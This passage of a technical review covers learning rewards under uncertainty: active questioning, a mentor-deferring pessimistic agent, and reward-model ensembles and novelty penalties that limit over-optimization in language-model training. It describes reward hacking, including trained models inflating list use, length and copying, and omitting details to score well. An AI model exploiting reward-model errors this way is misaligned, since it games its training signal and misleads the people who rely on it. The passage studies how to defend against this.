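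The program builds a list of five proxies from a pool of 100 by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the largest gain. Searching every possible list would mean evaluating about 75 million. In the experiments, adding proxies one at a time did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They asked 20 questions per experiment and measured regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively chosen lists did substantially better than random ones, especially later on, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was unlikely to address it.

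These results appear as curves without exact figures, but *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports numbers for a similar comparison. In its simulation, a learner needed 958 random questions to get its error in predicting preferences down to 10 percent, 563 when it chose questions for their information, and 413 when it combined information with a lookahead rule.

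Information gain does not measure how much an answer would improve the plan. Asking whether t is at least −2 yields 0.47 bits in both cases of the two-route example, but the answer is worth 1.8 points to an expected-reward planner in the first case and only 0.1 in the second.

The planner in these experiments maximizes the posterior mean reward, so the lower regret comes from the questions and not from caution. But when the intended reward was nonlinear and the program assumed it was linear, the posterior became narrow while regret stayed high. A worst-case planner would stop being cautious in that situation, because the sampled rewards would be similar to each other even though they were wrong.

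The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was in Lavaland, because all the questions are about behavior in that environment.

### Asking in batches

The batch version by Liampas moves the questions to the environments where the robot works:

1. The robot acts cautiously under its current posterior and stores the environments it encounters.
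2. When the batch is full, the program picks the list of candidate rewards with the highest expected information gain over the whole batch.
3. The person chooses the best reward on the list separately for each environment, and the program updates the posterior after each answer.
4. After a fixed number of lists, the program carries the posterior over to the next batch.

Caution helps most in the first step, when the robot may encounter terrain that no one has been asked about yet. The robot plans with the stepwise minimum or the variance penalty described earlier.

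Liampas counted how many answers the program needed to identify the intended reward:

| Environments per batch | Lists per batch | Lists needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

With a single environment and the same way of choosing lists, performance approached the optimum after about 50 questions, but the program never fully identified the reward. Asking about varied environments therefore helped more than asking extra questions about the same ones. When each of six batches introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers to perform optimally.

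The cautious planner lost reward only until the posterior had almost settled, and in the run with 10 environments per batch, a single list was enough to settle it. In that case, caution would affect the robot's behavior mainly while it collected its first batch, and fine-tuning the planner would matter much less than asking a person promptly.

However, one list required 10 separate judgments from the person. When Liampas also tried a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior never settled on one reward. The loop also selects questions only for the information they provide, whether or not they address what is limiting the cautious planner. The robot could therefore learn a good deal about familiar terrain while still avoiding a useful shortcut.

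### Who answers, and at what cost

None of these four methods has been tried on real people in the experiments described here.

| Study | Assumed answers | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | Always correct | Number of questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Always correct, about features the person understands | Number of features asked about |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Simulated, with random errors at a rate the program knows | Number of lists |
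| Liampas | Simulated from the intended reward, with random errors | Number of answers, one per environment |

Wrong answers do the most damage when a method permanently rules out rewards, because a single mistake can remove the intended reward from the plausible set. If each answer independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is 13 percent. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, although they suggest treating "I'm not sure" as evidence that the reward is close to b.

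A posterior can recover from random errors in a person's answers if the program has a reasonable estimate of how common they are. Mindermann and colleagues warn that assuming the answers are more accurate than they are can lead to overfitting. People's errors may not be random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models which features a person pays attention to when comparing two trajectories, and also selects its questions by information gain.

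When a robot should stop asking questions depends on how much trouble each one causes the person, not just on how many it asks. Suppose that in case one, the trouble of answering a question is equivalent to losing 2 points of reward. The better question raises the average reward by 1.8 points for an expected-reward planner and 2.3 for a maximin planner, so only the maximin planner should ask it. The maximin planner's caution therefore takes up the person's time as well as reducing the robot's reward.

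### A mentor who takes over

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace questions with a mentor who can choose an action on the agent's behalf. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is uncertain about the world as a whole, and each of its world-models predicts both observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It has a posterior over these models and another over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, the agent does the following:

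1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95 percent. (This β sets the agent's pessimism and has nothing to do with a designer's reliability.)
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. Call that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from the posteriors, and computes the value X of following that mentor policy in that world.
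4. It draws a positive random number Z, and defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 15 percent.

Cohen and Hutter's first main result is that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. As long as the mentor seems likely to do better, the agent keeps deferring some of the time. By deferring, it learns what happens under the mentor's policy, until all the models it still considers predict this correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor then approaches the true value, and the agent's own policy must have at least as high a worst-case value.

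The second result is about safety. Let E be any event, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1 - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The proof uses a second model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. c_E is the second model's prior probability divided by w(μ). Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes the second model in its worst case, and any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers. The designers don't need to be able to describe or recognize E.

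The guarantee requires a countable set of world-models that contains the true world. For the safety result, the set must also include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within slightly tighter limits. These conditions ensure that the set contains the second model. The rewards the agent receives must also stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor's policy must be among those the agent considers.

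This is a proof about an idealized agent, because nobody can compute the posterior over such a large set of models. It can also require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, keeping δ to 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the effective prior on the true model much larger. But the performance result covers only the limit, so it doesn't bound how long the agent will depend on its mentor. They add that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because some contain traps.

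The agent also receives no penalty for using the mentor's time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead sets two separate objectives, low regret and a number of requests for help that grows more slowly than time.

The safety result doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, so its value depends on how safely the mentor acts. It also treats good and bad events alike. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause a disaster, but it probably won't be the first to pick up a pot of gold either. It can still improve on the mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 point and another that earns half a point. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

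## Language models trained or filtered on the lowest of several reward estimates

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent, but since 2023 researchers have applied a form of pessimism that needs far less computation to language models. They train several reward models on people's comparisons of answers, score every answer with each model, and use the lowest score. In Lavaland, by contrast, the designer wrote the proxy reward by hand.

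### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

where x is the prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A lead of 1 point means that people prefer the answer 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95 percent. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

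The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains the language model to write answers that score higher, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimization). This training subtracts a penalty from the score, proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one.

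Both methods favor answers with high scores, including those the reward model scores too highly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. Best-of-4 selection returns a bad answer 0.4 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63 percent of the time. As optimization gets stronger, the score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

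### Five reward models and a larger judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of reward models, which plays the role of the plausible set. They compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the score

If three members score an answer 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0, the mean is −0.07, the minimum is −2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives −1.00. (Researchers also apply maximin across people with different preferences, but that minimum protects whoever the model serves worst and has nothing to do with errors about a single intended reward.)

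Human judgments are expensive, so Coste and colleagues replaced them with those of a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters. This model labeled the training comparisons and scored the final answers, so its reward is by definition the intended one. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble member in the main tests had 44 million. The five members learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

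The best-of-N tests selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean over-optimized when the labels were noisy. Unlike the Lavaland experiment, this test compared the minimum with averaging, and the results suggest that much of the benefit came from having five models. Compared with averaging, the minimum added protection against a late decline when the labels were noisy.

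PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum and penalizing variance both reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. In the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues picked the coefficient with the best final performance for each method, which a developer who doesn't have the intended reward can't do.

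They also measured how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times when the language model was trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it was trained with a variance penalty. So training on the mean moved the model toward answers that the members scored differently.

Ensembles with four members did noticeably better than those with three, and five members did about as well as four. Taking the minimum of so few members is only mildly cautious, because the lowest of five independent samples falls, on average, at about the 17th percentile of the distribution, compared with the 9th for ten.

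These methods take the minimum separately for each answer, as in the stepwise Lavaland planner. A rule that compared whole policies would instead find the one reward model that gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and use that reward model for every prompt.

### Where each reward model puts its zero

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding any constant to a reward model's scores for all the answers to a prompt therefore does not change how well the model fits the data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a minimum or median over several such models is therefore meaningless. Arbitrary constants had already caused the first risk-averse planners in Lavaland to fail.

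For example, suppose one member scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them −1 and 0. The minimums are −1 and 0, so the second answer wins. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores still leaves its score for the second answer 1 point higher, but the minimums become 5 and 3, so the first answer wins. The first answer has the higher mean in both cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. A score of zero then represents roughly the average quality of the answers that people compared.

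### Errors that every member shares

Taking the lowest estimate prevents over-optimization only if at least one reward model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the bad answer. If each of five models has an independent 20 percent chance of overrating it, all five will do so only 0.03 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, that rises to 20 percent, and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

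Eisenstein and colleagues tested how independent the reward models' errors are. Coste and colleagues had started every reward model from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one as a reward model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source.

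The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones agreed with people 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as a language model was trained to maximize the reward from one of them. Preference data therefore leaves the reward undetermined for the kinds of answers optimization produces, much as Lavaland's training maps left the value of lava undetermined.

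The benefit of an ensemble depended on how its members differed. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, a still larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the original language model:

| Reward used to select the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3 percent |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3 percent |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90 percent |

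The table uses the mean because it was usually the best rule or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall, though differences between the rules were small. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where the researchers suggest that variance between members may be a bigger problem. This could also explain why the minimum did better in the earlier study, where the members were small and a quarter of the labels were wrong. The minimum seems to help most when individual members are erratic.

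More pessimism does nothing about errors that all the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several of these by examining what the language models wrote after training:

- In the dialogue task, about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the answers, both for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they copied from the post.
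- Summaries trained to be faithful became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

The ensemble in these tests averaged its five scores, but taking the minimum would still give an inflated score if all five were inflated. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The judge, which had learned from the preference data, can have the same problem, and it detected less reward hacking than a separate language model that had not learned from that data.

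Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters. In its tests, this design reduced over-optimization compared with ordinary PPO. The three outputs share almost all of their network, so the results on pretraining suggest they would share more of their errors than separate models do.

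### Training the members on separate data

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the preference data into equal parts and train one language model on each to form an ensemble. Each model learns by a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the preference comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model because the trained language model implies a reward for each answer, which is higher if training has made that answer more probable.

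Taking the lowest implied reward for each answer amounts to taking its lowest probability, apart from a correction for each prompt. Suppose one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The combined model therefore gives the highest probability to the middle answer, which both members rank second.

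The algorithm can't rescale over every possible answer, so it draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability for the answer. In this example it accepts half of its draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more.

The correction for each prompt again adjusts the zero point, by subtracting a member's average implied reward over the answers to that prompt in the other members' data.

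Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for ordinary DPO it depends on how well they cover all policies. In their experiments, the method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data were less accurate, so they gave every ensemble member all the data instead of splitting it.

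### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from a single game. The reward of an answer is uncertain, with distribution p. An opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains after the opponent's best move:

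$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big[ E_Q[r] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big] = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts probability toward low rewards.

The three scores from before are 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0, each with probability one third. With β set to 1, the exponentials are 0.37, 0.45 and 7.39, and their average is 2.74. The logarithm of 2.74 is about 1.01, so the effective reward is −1.01. The opponent puts 90 percent of the probability on the lowest score, which lowers the expected reward to −1.71 and incurs a penalty of 0.71.

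When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free and the result is the minimum. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \dots$$

Dropping the remaining terms gives the rule that Coste and colleagues used, with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if p is a normal distribution. For other distributions it can go badly wrong when β is small:

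| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.45 | −1.94 |
| 0.1 | −1.89 | −9.44 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below −2, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the remaining terms well. Even the estimate of the variance is uncertain by about 71 percent with five members.

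Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient, also called β, of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. This leaves nothing more to tune, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and don't have to be equal. The earlier PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would set λ to 50. Coste and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in one PPO comparison and 0.5 for best-of-N selection. At β = 0.01, the full formula for five members gives a score at most 0.016 above the minimum, so it is effectively worst-case scoring. The recommended variance penalty can give a score far below the minimum, such as about −94 for the three scores above. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments to show whether the full formula or the variance penalty would work with this β.

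The same paper gives a second derivation, in which uncertainty raises the reward. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages this over the uncertain reward. The result is β log E[exp(r/β)], or +0.53 for the three scores. So caution comes from assuming an opponent rather than from treating the reward as uncertain.

If every member scores an answer 1.0, the formula gives 1.0 for every β, even if all the members are wrong. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress that the spread of p has to reflect real uncertainty. They suggest training on graded preferences instead of simple choices, because a choice that people make 51 percent of the time can get the same label as one they make 99 percent of the time.

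### The worst reward that still correlates with the proxy

An opponent who can only choose among trained reward models can't exploit an error that they all share. Liu and colleagues let the opponent construct any reward function that has the right correlation with the proxy. With all rewards scaled as before to mean 0 and variance 1 under a reference policy, such as the language model before training, the opponent chooses from the set

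$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{ R \;:\; E_{\text{ref}}[R] = 0,\;\; E_{\text{ref}}[R^2] = 1,\;\; E_{\text{ref}}[R \cdot R_{\text{proxy}}] = r \big\}$$

where r is the correlation. This set includes rewards that penalize lists, even if every reward model in an ensemble favors them.

The worst-case value given earlier was rJ − √(1 − r²)√(D − J²), where J is the policy's average proxy reward and D its distance from the reference policy. If the intended reward is in the set and the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the intended reward rises by at least this amount. The amount is positive only if J is greater than √(1 − r²) times √D. If a language model goes from 8 percent lists to 50 percent and doesn't otherwise change, D is about 2.4 and J can be at most 1.55 standard deviations. With r = 0.4, an improvement is guaranteed only if J is above 1.42. With r = 0.9, J has to be above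 only 0.68. When the proxy is a weak guide to the intended reward, a policy that moves far from the reference is guaranteed to improve only if nearly all of that movement raises the proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose management, a tomato-watering gridworld and a language model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes distance from the reference policy. In the language-model test, they also compared it with an ensemble. The proxy reward in that test came from a model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one with 8 billion.

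Their method achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO, which is unsurprising because it maximizes worst-case return, and remained competitive on the true reward. The comparison with the ensemble is more informative. The ensemble improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than their method's. This is one test with one small proxy, but it fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared errors.

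A second version of the method limits the opponent to nonnegative weights on known features. In the pandemic test, the true reward includes a political cost that the proxy leaves out. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies with features missing from training, the restricted version lost much of its advantage, while the general version hardly changed. The general version's extra pessimism protected it against an incomplete list of features in this test.

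The general opponent's rewards have no lower limit outside the reference policy's behavior, so a policy that strays there has no finite worst-case return. Liu and colleagues leave those trajectories out of the evaluation and report how often the policy strays. They choose r by training policies with several values and keeping the value that gives the best worst-case return, which is r = 0.4 for the language model. Unlike ORPO's selection method, this doesn't require the true reward. But they acknowledge that when the actual correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

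### A penalty for unusual answers

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that future methods should measure directly how far an answer is from the training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N selection with a single reward model. They adapt a technique from exploration, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict, and turn the bonus into a penalty:

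1. Take the internal representation of each answer from a middle layer of the reward model.
2. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce this representation on typical answers from the language model.
3. For a new answer, measure the predictor's squared error. The error is small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract λ times this error from the reward and select the answer with the highest result.

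They tested this with a language model of 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems). An answer counts only if it is correct, so these tests have a clear intended reward. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
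|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty works well on GSM8K. The reward model alone loses almost 8 points of accuracy as N grows, but with the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 is higher than the reward model alone reaches at any N. On the other two tests, the penalty also improves accuracy at N = 512, but the reward model alone is more accurate at its best N, so a developer who knew that N could have done better by generating fewer answers.

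The last column shows the results when selection ignores the reward and picks the most familiar-looking answer. This was the best method on both of the unfamiliar tests. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model had become so unreliable on these problems that using it at all did harm. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the reward model's failure than of the right amount of caution. It also depends on correct answers looking typical. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a wordy wrong answer from first in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required format. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

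How well the penalty works depends on the predictor's target and accuracy. When the predictor was trained to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9 percent. A more accurate predictor could also work less well, because it learned to reproduce unusual answers too and no longer flagged them.

The novelty penalty and the correlation method cover different kinds of error. Lists already made up 8 percent of the answers in the dialogue data, so a single list is not very unusual and may get only a small penalty. But a language model that wrote lists half the time was unusual, and Liu and colleagues' penalty would register this change because it compares whole distributions of answers.

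### When the minimum is zero for every answer

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a case where using the minimum reward fails even though the plausible set contains the intended reward. In the earlier cases, pessimism failed because the set was too narrow.

In this setting, an answer is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. The training data consist of prompts, several answers to each from a reference model, and labels marking which answers are good. The learner must then pick a good answer from a set of candidates for a new prompt. The reference model has at least some fixed chance of writing a good answer, so a large enough set almost certainly contains one. If each answer has a 20 percent chance of being good, a set of 15 contains a good one more than 95 percent of the time.

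The pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits the training labels and makes at least one candidate good. It finds the lowest reward any of these functions assigns to each candidate, and picks a candidate whose lowest reward is 1.

This sometimes works perfectly. Suppose the possible answers are numbered, and for each prompt all the answers up to some unknown cutoff are good. Since at least one candidate is good, the lowest-numbered candidate must be good. Every remaining reward function gives it a 1, so the pessimistic learner picks it without knowing the cutoff.

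In the counterexample, there are infinitely many prompts and only two possible answers, A and B. A is good for every prompt except one, for which B is good. The other answer to each prompt may be good or bad. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception.

Suppose a new prompt has both A and B among its candidates. B may be bad if the prompt is ordinary, and A may be bad if it is the exception, so some of the remaining reward functions give A a 0 and others give B a 0. The minimum is 0 for both, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. Yet a learner that always picks A for new prompts is wrong for at most one prompt out of infinitely many.

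The example requires that the new prompt did not occur in training, both answers are among the candidates, and the training data haven't revealed the exception. If the data had included a prompt for which A was bad, the learner would know that A is good for all the others, and taking the minimum would work again.

It also requires taking the minimum separately for each answer. Suppose there were 1,000 equally likely new prompts. Under any one of the remaining reward functions, "always pick A" is right for at least 999 of them. A maximin rule that compares whole policies would therefore do well, because its worst case can include only one exception. The answer-by-answer minimum allows a different exception for every prompt. A planner that averages over the reward functions would also choose A. If each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to be the exception and the undetermined rewards are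 coin tosses, A is good for a new prompt with probability 99.95 percent and B with probability just over 50 percent.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the task without a prior by learning to compare answers instead of scoring them. They train a program to pick the good answer from pairs in the training data that contain one good and one bad answer. For a new prompt, they use the program to compare every pair of candidates and output the candidate with the most wins. If the program picks correctly in every mixed pair, each good candidate beats all the bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat only the other bad ones, so the winner must be good.

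They prove that a class of reward functions is learnable in this setting exactly when what they call its alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class allows every possible combination of winners. It is 1 in the counterexample, because B can be the only good answer for just one prompt. The amount of training data needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension and to the square of the number of candidates.
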